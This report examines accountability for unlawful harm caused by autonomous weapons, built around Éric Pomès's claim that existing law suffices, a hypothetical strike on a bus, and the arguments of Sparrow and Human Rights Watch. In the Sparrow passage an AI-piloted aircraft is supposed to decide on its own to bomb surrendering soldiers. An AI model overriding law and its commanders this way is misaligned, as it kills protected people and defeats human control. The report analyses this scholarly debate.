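# Éric Pomès on responsibility and the accountability gap for autonomous weapon systems

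## Who is Éric Pomès, and what has he written about military robots?

Éric Pomès is a French scholar of public and international law who teaches at the Institut catholique d'études supérieures (ICES), a private Catholic college in La Roche-sur-Yon, in western France. He has written on military robots, cyber attacks and international security. In the French debate on autonomous weapons, he opposes a ban, arguing that existing law is enough to deal with abuses.

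That view goes against a common criticism of these weapons. Critics argue that if a machine picks its own target and unlawfully kills civilians, a court may find nobody it can properly convict or order to pay. This is usually called an accountability gap, meaning that there is no proper way to hold any person or body accountable for unlawful harm.

### Autonomous weapons and drones

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. French writers often use the abbreviation SALA, for *système d'armes létal autonome*. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, defined "lethal autonomous robots" in almost the same way. In *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires*, he also raised the worry about accountability discussed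 below.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, even when it carries the same missile. The drone has no crew on board, but a pilot watches its video feed, and a person decides that a particular vehicle is the target. Nobody makes that decision when the weapon is autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, points out that the user of an autonomous weapon neither chooses nor knows the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. The user instead chooses what kind of object the weapon should attack, over what area and for how long.

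Suppose a commander launches a munition that will circle over a ten-kilometre strip of farmland for two hours and dive on any vehicle whose shape and heat match those of a tank. The commander has decided to attack tanks in that strip. Whether the munition hits a tank, and which one, depends on its sensors and software and on which vehicles drive past.

Didier Danet, a management scholar at the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy, made the same distinction in Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »*, when he introduced a 2015 collection of essays to which Pomès contributed. Danet wrote that the robots then in service were remote-controlled, and that the problems they raised came from human piloting errors or from the policies they served, such as the American programme of targeted killings. He thought "killer robots" would raise different kinds of questions.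 Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, another contributor to the book, argued that a single legal analysis covering both would run into serious obstacles in court.

Danet also thought there was no hurry, since remote-controlled machines would remain the practical concern for a long time. That part of the 2015 case is now outdated. In *Une opportunité unique de prévenir la mise au point d’armes autonomes inacceptables* (2026), the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as already in existence and spreading fast. It wrote the paper ahead of the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed the subject since 2014. It urged governments to use the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol.

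### What international humanitarian law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds all sides, regardless of which side was right to go to war. Its main rules on attacks, set out in the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, cover distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. They also may not attack indiscriminately, for instance with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Critics often say that autonomous weapons break this rule because they cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that these critics misunderstand the principle,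 define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are developing and using them.

The first of these points has some merit. The rule forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and a person who fires at a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake has not done that. The same reasoning can cover a commander whose well-tested munition hits a tractor, but not one who launched a munition over farmland knowing that it often misidentified tractors as tanks.

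Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must hold back if they expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the eventual toll. A drone pilot can make this estimate for one vehicle on one road, but the commander in the example has to make it at launch for every strike the munition might carry out in the next two hours, including one on a tank parked beside a clinic.

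Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics to minimize civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Autonomy complicates this last duty most. If the munition has no radio link back to its user, nobody can call it off, so the user has to rely on precautions taken before launch, such as testing the munition and limiting the area and duration of its search.

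All these duties fall on people and states, and a machine cannot owe them. It also follows that a civilian death is not always unlawful. Some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause will be lawful under the same rules that excuse some deaths from artillery. An accountability gap, as defined above, can only arise where somebody's rights under the law were violated.

### Legal and moral responsibility

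Being legally responsible means being answerable under a rule, usually to an institution that can impose a consequence. Individual criminal responsibility normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, so a prosecutor has to prove something about what the accused intended or knew. State responsibility is a state's duty to answer and make reparation for breaches of international law attributable to it. It generally requires no guilty individual, so a state can owe reparation for what its army did even if every soldier involved would be acquitted.

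Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame someone, which usually depends on what they knew, what they could control and what they could reasonably have foreseen. When nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Legal and moral responsibility often do not coincide. An officer may deserve blame for a careless launch but never be tried, because the evidence was destroyed with the munition or no court has jurisdiction. A government may pay compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault. A legal system could therefore close the accountability gap by holding somebody legally liable for every unlawful strike, yet leave the responsibility gap unchanged. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is concerned mainly with fair blame, while the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch also stresses the legal problem.

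Heyns warned that the use of such robots might be unacceptable because nobody can devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them. This claim covers any possible legal system, so it is harder to defend than the claim that present law has gaps. Scholars are still studying present law too. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom, when an AI application selects a target and civilians die.

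### Pomès's writings on robots

Pomès published a journal article on military robots and security in 2015, and a chapter on the proposed ban the same year. He may have published others on military robots. The chapter was not available to read, and this report relies on a single sentence by Danet for his view of responsibility.

*Robotisation et sécurité internationale* (Pomès, 2015) appeared in July 2015 in *PSEI*, a French journal of peace and security studies. Pomès starts from the observation that robots on the battlefield have become a reality, and asks whether their development causes international insecurity or results from insecurity that already exists. According to the abstract, the relationship is complex, since robotisation can feed insecurity but can also help to remedy it under certain conditions. The abstract does not name those conditions or discuss responsibility.

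The direction of causation matters for policy. If states build robots because they feel threatened, a ban leaves the threat in place and gives them a reason to cheat. If robots make war more likely, restricting them removes part of the cause. The ICRC now describes causation in both directions. It says that more conflicts and an arms race speed up the development of autonomous weapons, which in turn raise the risk of escalation. This fits the pessimistic part of Pomès's claim, but the optimistic part is harder to assess without knowing the conditions.

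The abstract also concerns robotised systems in general, which include remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. Pomès's claims there about security do not necessarily apply to a weapon that selects its own targets.

The chapter bears more directly on accountability. *Drones et killer robots* (Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel, 2015) brought together French and foreign specialists in the science, law and ethics of robotics to discuss, among other things, whether to prohibit robots that could decide on their own to open fire. The book came out of a longer effort at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. *La guerre robotisée* (Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel, 2012) contains the proceedings of a conference that the academy organised in November 2011, and an American army press later published an English-language volume, *Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014). Library records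 for these earlier books name the editors but not the chapter authors, so it is unclear whether Pomès took part.

In the 2015 book, Jean-Marie Fardeau argued for a ban on behalf of Human Rights Watch, and two contributors, Danet and Pomès, opposed it. Danet argued that a ban would have little effect, partly because autonomy is so hard to define exactly. Pomès, according to Danet's report for Theatrum Belli, argued that existing norms are enough to prevent and punish the abuses that people might commit using autonomous robots.

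Danet co-edited the book, so he is well placed to comment on it. He also shared Pomès's opposition to a ban, and he used his introduction to argue that the fear of a "legal void" around military robots is foolish. His example was the French Civil Code. Its articles on liability, from article 1382 onwards, are older than the car, but judges still applied them to road accidents.

The example shows that old law can apply to new machines, but also that making it work may take considerable effort. In 1930 France's highest civil court had to read into the civil code a presumption that whoever has a thing in their keeping is liable for the harm it causes, because victims of car accidents often could not prove that a driver was at fault. In 1985 parliament passed a separate statute on compensation for traffic accidents. Cars were always covered by law, yet for decades that law left some victims without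 a remedy. Those who warn of an accountability gap for autonomous weapons can therefore accept everything Danet says about the legal void and still argue that the gap exists.

How far the same reply applies to Pomès's own claim depends partly on wording. Danet's verb for "punish", *sanctionner*, covers civil and administrative consequences as well as criminal penalties in French legal usage. On that reading, Pomès need not hold that somebody will go to prison for every unlawful strike, and ordering a state to pay reparation might be enough. But the phrase about abuses committed "by means of" robots suggests a person who misuses a machine. Existing criminal law handles that case fairly easily, since a commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against a village has the guilty mind that a prosecutor needs. A harder case is a munition that misidentifies a tractor as a tank after a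 launch that nobody meant as an attack on civilians. Danet's sentence leaves it unclear whether Pomès had this case in mind.

In the same year, Pomès also wrote on a related question, when states may use force. *Cyber Attack and Self-Defence* (Pomès, 2015) discusses the balance between a state's right to defend itself and the protection of international peace.

More recently, Pomès has returned to unmanned systems, at least as a speaker. Université de Toulon's *Actualité de l’encadrement juridique des drones* (2026), the programme for a February 2026 study day on the law of drones, lists a talk by him on drones and the law of peacekeeping. The United Nations has flown unarmed surveillance drones in peacekeeping since 2013, starting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and this is one setting in which robots might help to remedy insecurity. The talk's title doesn't show whether he has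 changed his mind about autonomous weapons since 2015.

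## Who can be held legally responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm?

A court could consider holding the operator, the programmers, the commander, the manufacturer or the state responsible for an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon, but not the weapon itself. Berrendorf, a doctoral researcher in criminal law at the University of Liège, treats such weapons as instruments of an offence rather than actors in it, and examines the criminal and civil responsibility of those who develop, deploy and use them.

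A hypothetical case helps compare these actors. During a war between two states, a brigade commander authorises an autonomous munition to search eight kilometres of road for one hour at dusk and destroy any armoured troop carrier it detects. An operator enters these limits and activates it. Twenty minutes later, the munition classifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing thirty passengers. The brigade knew that families were leaving the area by that road. It also had an unopened test report showing that at dusk the munition mistook a bus for a troop carrier in one trial out of fifty.

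Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Reading the report was feasible, so the launch was unlawful, but nobody wanted to kill the passengers.

In *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), Pomès argues that humanitarian law is flexible enough to adapt to robots and cyber war, and that claims that it is obsolete are mainly political. Neither the article's abstract nor Danet's sentence about punishing abuses distinguishes between the responsibility of the operator, programmer, commander, manufacturer and state.

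### The operator

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute of 1998, which makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. By default, Article 30 of the statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

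The operator in the bus case meant to activate the munition but expected it to hit troop carriers. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, rules out guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, so the ICC would have to acquit the operator.

It would convict an operator who saw that the only vehicle on the road was a bus and activated the munition because it would mistake the bus for a troop carrier. According to Danet, Pomès thinks existing norms can punish this kind of abuse, and Pomès is right about this version of the case.

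Lawyers disagree about whether an operator is responsible if they have read the test report, realise that the munition might hit a bus and activate it anyway. Common-law systems call this recklessness. Many civil-law systems have a near equivalent, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. ICC judges allowed for *dolus eventualis* in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Another chamber rejected it in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and in 2014 the court's Appeals Chamber settled on a standard of "virtual certainty", which a one-in-fifty risk falls far short of.

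The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a less demanding standard in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians, the wording of Additional Protocol I, includes doing so recklessly. Some argue that the ICC should take the same view, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies only "unless otherwise provided" and the older law on attacks does provide otherwise. But the Statute's own definition of the crime contains the word "intentionally". A national court applying the Protocol's wording might therefore convict a reckless operator whom the ICC would acquit, though the prosecutor would still have to show that the operator had no good reason to run the risk.

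This difficulty is older than autonomous weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believing the Taliban held the building. At least 42 people died. The American military disciplined sixteen personnel but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that none had known they were striking a hospital.

### The programmer

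An engineer who trained the munition's image classifier four years earlier, in peacetime, would need the same mental element as the operator to be guilty, but is even less likely to have had it, knowing nothing of this road or this bus. Sabotage is the exception. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person is innocent, so an engineer who secretly trained the munition to attack buses might be guilty even if the operator and the commander were not.

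Timing is another problem, because there was no armed conflict when the engineer did the work. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and the accused must have been aware of the facts that established the conflict's existence. A prosecutor could reasonably reply that the crime is the strike, which did happen during a war, and that an accomplice may give help long before a crime. But an accomplice must assist someone else's crime, and in the bus case the operator and the commander may have committed none. The Rome Statute also requires most accomplices to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who merely knew that the classifier performed badly at dusk had no such purpose.

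The timing objection is much weaker if the company keeps updating the classifier during the war. An engineer who receives reports of destroyed buses and sends out the next version unchanged would find it much harder to deny responsibility than one who finished work four years before.

A prosecutor who wants to charge an engineer has to find the right one. Some people wrote the code, others labelled the training images, and army officials decided what error rate they would accept. The classifier may have made the error even though nobody did their work badly, because every classifier makes some errors.

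### The commander

The commander can be directly liable for ordering the attack. The commander can also be liable under command responsibility, which covers a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Discussions of autonomous weapons often conflate the two.

A commander can be directly liable under Article 25 for ordering a crime that then occurs or is attempted. The prosecutor must prove the same intent and knowledge as for the operator. An order to destroy troop carriers isn't an order to attack civilians, so a commander who never saw the test report would probably escape conviction. In practice, though, commanders are easier to convict than operators because they receive test results and traffic reports and can choose another weapon or another time.

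The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. This could apply to a commander whose real target was troop carriers but who knew that the munition would also destroy several packed buses. It doesn't apply to a commander who should have known this but didn't.

Repeated use complicates the question of knowledge. Suppose the commander has read the report and authorises 200 such munitions over a month, each of which comes across one bus at dusk. At an error rate of one in fifty, the commander should expect about four destroyed buses. The probability of at least one is about 98 per cent, so the commander is close to certain that a bus will be destroyed, although no single launch is likely to destroy one. Defence counsel would argue that each launch is a separate attack with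 a risk of only 2 per cent, while a prosecutor would try to treat the month as one course of conduct. Article 30 does not settle whether to assess the launches separately or together, and a prosecutor who won this point would still have to show that the attacks were directed at civilians or that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

Command responsibility under Article 28 has a lower mental threshold for military commanders. It is enough that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it, and a commander who left the test report unopened might well meet that test. But the accused must also have had effective command or authority over those forces, and the forces must have committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. Finally, the commander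 must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

These elements are hard to apply when the supposed subordinate is a munition. The ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and a munition has no intent or knowledge, so it cannot commit the crime that the commander is supposed to have failed to prevent. A commander also cannot punish it or refer it to a prosecutor. The duty to prevent is easier to apply, since a commander can ground a weapon after its first mistake, but that would prevent a malfunction rather than a crime.

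Article 22 of the statute makes it hard for judges to interpret "forces" as including machines. It requires them to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A prosecutor can still use Article 28 when a human subordinate commits the crime. If the operator aimed the munition at the bus on purpose, and the commander had ignored earlier reports of the same operator doing this, Article 28 applies just as it would if the operator had used a rifle.

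The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, acknowledged in a report on autonomous weapons that it could be difficult to establish international criminal responsibility for the violations they cause. In April 2021 the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the French armed forces minister, argued in *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* that fully autonomous weapons would break the chain of command. It also argued that they would conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be able to dispose freely of its armed force, offer no assurance of respect for humanitarian law and go against French military ethics.

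The chain-of-command argument is roughly that military authority passes down through orders, and a superior can answer for what a subordinate does with each order. On this view, a weapon that chooses its own actions makes decisions that no superior assigned to it, so nobody above it can answer for them.

The committee uses SALA to mean a system that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework set for it and act without any assessment or order from the command. This definition is narrower than "a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further intervention". The committee's refusal does not extend to lethal weapons that merely incorporate some autonomy, which it calls SALIA and accepts under conditions. A munition confined to one road, one hour and one class of vehicle is probably a SALIA. Its chain of command is intact, since the commander authorised it and the operator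 activated it. Investigators can therefore identify whom to question about the bus, but a conviction also requires a guilty mind, which the chain of command does not establish.

### The manufacturer

Companies cannot stand trial at the ICC, so the bereaved families would have to sue the maker of the munition in a national court. Civil claims have a major advantage over prosecutions because in many countries a maker is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the maker was not careless.

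A munition is hard to call defective, however, if the army knew its error rate when buying it. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The maker of the munition that hit the bus would cite the test report in the brigade's files to show that the army knew the error rate.

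American courts have also shielded weapons makers from liability because the harm occurred in combat. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people targeted in combat, even those targeted by mistake.

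European product liability law is becoming more favorable to claimants in some respects. A new European Union directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It is uncertain how much the directive would help victims of a munition used in a war outside Europe, partly because the court would first have to decide which country's law applies.

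The families would find it hard to prove their case in any country, because the munition destroyed itself along with the bus, and the army that launched it holds the logs and may classify them. They would also have to show that a defect killed their relatives, while the company would blame the commander's choice of road and time.

### The state

The law of state responsibility attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation for violations of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol if the case demands it.

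Launching the munition without checking its known weaknesses was the act of the commander and the operator, who are persons forming part of the armed forces, so the bus case does not depend on treating the munition as such a person. The families do not have to prove a guilty mind, because carelessness can breach the duty to take feasible precautions. A tribunal would not have to decide which staff officer should have opened the report.

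Magdalena Pacholska, a scholar of international law, builds on this difference in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023). She accepts that some military AI may make individual responsibility harder to establish, but argues that it raises no unique problem for state responsibility. A commander must always authorise a weapon's use in accordance with humanitarian law, and the state is responsible for that decision. Some weapons could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, and the French committee rejects weapons of this kind. Pacholska suggests treating them as agents of the state, much like its organs. The state would then be responsible for what such a weapon did as well as for the decision to launch it.

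Pacholska's argument succeeds for the bus case as described. It is less certain to work if the staff had read everything and the tests had revealed no errors. The passengers would still have died, but the army might have broken no rule, because lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the principle of distinction when its forces hit civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska sees this uncertainty as a weakness of humanitarian law that predates AI. That is fair, although autonomous weapons could make such mistakes more common.

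Even if a state is legally responsible, the families may not obtain money from it. Claims under Article 91 usually pass between governments, and a government may decline to pursue one. If the families sue in their own courts, the foreign state can normally plead immunity for its forces' wartime acts, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 in a case between Germany and Italy. States often prefer to pay without conceding that they broke the law. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655 but admitted no legal liability. If a rebel group had launched the munition, there might be no state to hold responsible.

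State responsibility cannot be used to punish individuals. The state pays compensation from the public budget, and the commander may remain in command of the brigade. A state can agree to discipline or prosecute those involved as part of making amends, but it can prosecute them only for an offence that fits what they did.

A state can also break the law before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A proper review of the munition would have examined how it performs at dusk on a road with civilian traffic, and might have led the army to forbid such launches. If the state skipped the review, it committed a separate breach and is responsible for it even if the munition never hits a civilian.

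But outsiders can rarely check this. In a report excerpted in Bobillier's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, Heyns observed that weapons review is an internal process and that states cannot be obliged to disclose the results. The families might never learn whether a review took place. Even after lawyers have approved a munition, a software update can change how it recognises vehicles.

### The November 2026 review conference

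The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026 gave states a chance to begin turning these general rules into specific ones. The ICRC had urged them to open negotiations on a new protocol, but the conference did not agree to do so. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the conference decided on 20 November that a group of governmental experts should continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding.

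On 4 September, the experts adopted by consensus a report containing a set of elements for a future instrument, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, as their chair explained in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). Under an earlier version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals were to remain accountable for their decisions about these weapons at all times, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The draft applied this to a weapon's whole life cycle, which would include development and testing as well as launch.

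Under this wording, a government could not blame the munition for what happened to the bus. The wording would not be enough to convict the commander, because the draft ties accountability to "applicable international law", which includes the mental element that the commander lacked. The draft also creates no new crime and no fund for victims.

Other parts of the draft could matter more in practice. They called for realistic testing, training for operators and those in the chain of command, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the text then under discussion or a stronger one, and singled out a paragraph on human control that included oversight by a "responsible chain of command". If states made duties like these binding, the families could point to a specific rule that the brigade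 broke when it left the test report unopened. At present they have to rely on the general duty to take feasible precautions, and the army can dispute what was feasible.

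## Do Sparrow and Human Rights Watch show that there is a gap, and where does Pomès stand?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Unlike the brigade in the bus case, which destroyed the wrong vehicle by mistake, the machine understands the situation and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did the same would be a war criminal, and Sparrow asked who is responsible when there is no pilot.

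### Sparrow's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the only candidates are the people who programmed it, the commander who ordered its use and the machine.
3. Blaming the programmers or the commander would be unfair, because neither controlled what the machine chose to do.
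4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Using such a weapon in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the people killed. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even enemies in war relate to each other as persons, and that the least an army owes those it kills is that somebody accept responsibility for their deaths. The premise applies to types of weapon rather than single incidents. An army can fight justly without ever finding out who fired a particular shell, but not with a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

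Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took over that risk by using it. He also thinks a system that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

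An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that miss, and a commander could likewise be held responsible for a robot that attacks the wrong people. Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair as the robot's autonomy increases, because the commander's orders determine less of what it does. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?*, a popular account of the argument, argues that human soldiers who fire on civilians after an order to engage only the enemy are themselves guilty, while a robot that does so cannot take the blame.

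For Sparrow, a robot cannot be held responsible because responsibility makes sense only if punishment is possible, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. An army could scrap the robot, as it could a truck, but this would not punish it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer and feel remorse, sending it to die in a soldier's place would raise the same moral objections as sending a person.

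Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so the officer who sends the child into a village does not fully control what happens there. But the child does not understand killing well enough to bear full responsibility for it. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are also independent enough to make it doubtful that their commander is to blame, but cannot be held responsible themselves. He acknowledges that there are other reasons not to use child soldiers, above all the harm to the children, that do not apply to robots.

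The comparison also points to a weakness in the argument. Most people would readily blame the officer for what the child did. Using children under fifteen to fight is itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, and an officer who sends an armed child among civilians creates an obvious danger. This is reckless largely because the child is unpredictable.

### The commander's choice

The best reply to Sparrow applies the same reasoning to robots. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and uses it anyway is responsible for that choice, and so for the deaths it foreseeably risked. Lukas Filler turns this into a rule in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by an American centre for security studies. Humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do, though it does not require the weapons to have intentions. If commanders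 cannot reliably understand a system in the setting where they plan to use it, they may not use it, and those who authorise its use anyway are morally culpable.

No commander could reasonably launch an aircraft like Sparrow's, which might decide to massacre prisoners with a probability that nobody can estimate. Anyone who did would deserve blame for the massacre, so the example does not show a gap in responsibility.

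The reply is weaker when the risk was reasonable. Suppose a munition has misidentified one vehicle in 20,000 realistic trials. A commander uses it on a road that scouts have just reported clear of civilians, because every other available weapon would endanger a nearby village. The munition hits an ambulance that nobody knew was coming. The commander chose to run a risk but was right to do so, and blaming them for the result would be unfair.

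Whether this case supports Sparrow's argument depends on what his first premise requires. If it requires that someone deserve blame for every death, it is too strict, because it would also rule out artillery. A shell with an undetectable flaw can hit a house even though the gunners and the factory did everything right. If it requires only that someone answer for the deaths, by explaining the decision and why the risk was worth taking, the commander can do that. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the crucial moral question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly, rather than who is responsible.

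Sparrow could answer that his aircraft, unlike a faulty shell, makes decisions. The murder of prisoners is worse than an accident, and it seems wrong to treat it as an accident because a machine carried it out. This argument has some force for the aircraft he describes, and perhaps for the systems that the French defence ethics committee calls SALA, which can change their own operating rules. It has much less force for a munition with an image classifier, whose errors are more like a shell's malfunction than a soldier's disobedience.

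### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines what would happen if prosecutors or victims went to court. It concerns weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", so a munition that a commander confines to one road for one hour may fall outside its argument. Its statement that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist is out of date. De Roucy Rochegonde (2026) cites a *New Scientist* article from June 2026 on the first killings of soldiers by fully autonomous drones.

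Human Rights Watch concedes that courts could convict a commander or operator who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime, but expects this to be rare. It expects most other prosecutions to fail for the same reasons as in the bus case. It adds that even if the law treated the robot as a subordinate, the commander might lack the technical knowledge to foresee what it would do, or might be unable to stop it because communications had failed or it acted too fast. National courts that accept recklessness as a sufficient mental state could convict more people than Human Rights Watch expects.

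Civil suits do not require criminal intent, but Human Rights Watch expects most of them to fail too. Its main example is the United States, which is generally friendly to litigation and a leader in autonomous technology. Few victims could afford the lawyers and technical experts. The American military is immune from suits over combat, acts committed abroad, and policy decisions, which probably include its choice of weapons. Its contractors share some of this protection. A victim who overcame these obstacles would still have to prove that the robot was defective. A civilian's death does not prove this, since the robot may have acted lawfully, and a court may have no comparable weapon against which to judge the design.

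A government could avoid these lawsuits by compensating everyone who proves harm, without asking who was at fault. Human Rights Watch replies that compensation alone is not accountability, because victims are also entitled to see the guilty condemned and punishment is supposed to deter others. Fear of punishment cannot deter a robot, and people who expect never to face a court have less reason to be careful. The organisation adds that humanitarian law requires personal accountability for war crimes, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy.

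The point about deterrence is only partly convincing. Fear of losing a command or facing a negligence judgment could be enough to make an officer read a test report. Human Rights Watch accepts that civil liability deters to some degree, but objects that civil penalties are milder than criminal ones and carry less condemnation.

It proposes banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It doubts that states would respect rules limiting where and how to use them, and cites cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their defenders argued that armies could lawfully drop them on a lone military target in the desert, yet even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. This is good evidence against relying on restrictions, but the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions has not stopped their use either. Russia and Ukraine,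 which never joined it, have used them since 2022.

Human Rights Watch (2016) repeated the call for a preventive ban before that year's review conference. Its *Répondre à l'appel* (2018) described a ban as a moral and legal imperative, relying largely on the Martens clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Legislatures could remove at least part of the gap that Human Rights Watch describes, for instance by making the reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime or by lifting contractors' immunity. They could not remove the gap that Sparrow describes, because some of the people convicted under such laws might not deserve punishment. In the bus case, by contrast, Sparrow's problem hardly arises, because whoever left the test report unopened deserves blame, but the families may still find nobody whom a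 court will convict or order to pay.

The two arguments overlap in places. Human Rights Watch calls it unreasonable to punish a programmer who could not foresee what the robot would do, and Sparrow makes a similar point about fairness.

### Comparing machines with human soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2023 that human warfare has comparable accountability gaps. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), summarises and disputes his argument. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks the gaps autonomous weapons create matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".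 He expects machines to misidentify targets less often than people do, which would make the gaps smaller.

Whether machines widen the gap depends on whether one measures the share of mistakes that are nobody's fault or the number of them. Suppose human crews make 100 mistaken strikes, 80 of which are nobody's fault, while machines doing the same job make 40, of which 38 are nobody's fault. The share rises from 80 to 95 per cent, but the number falls from 80 to 38. A victim who wants someone to answer for a strike has reason to care about the share. Heller's argument is about the number, which a civilian who has not yet been hit has reason to prefer as the measure.

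His comparison works less well for atrocities like the one Sparrow imagined. When soldiers murder prisoners, there is a murderer to convict.

Bo agrees that human warfare already has an accountability gap, but doubts that anyone can compare it with the one machines create. We lack statistics on human targeting errors, states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines, and a rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next war. This is a fair objection to Heller's optimism, though the same lack of data makes it hard for critics to show that machines do worse.

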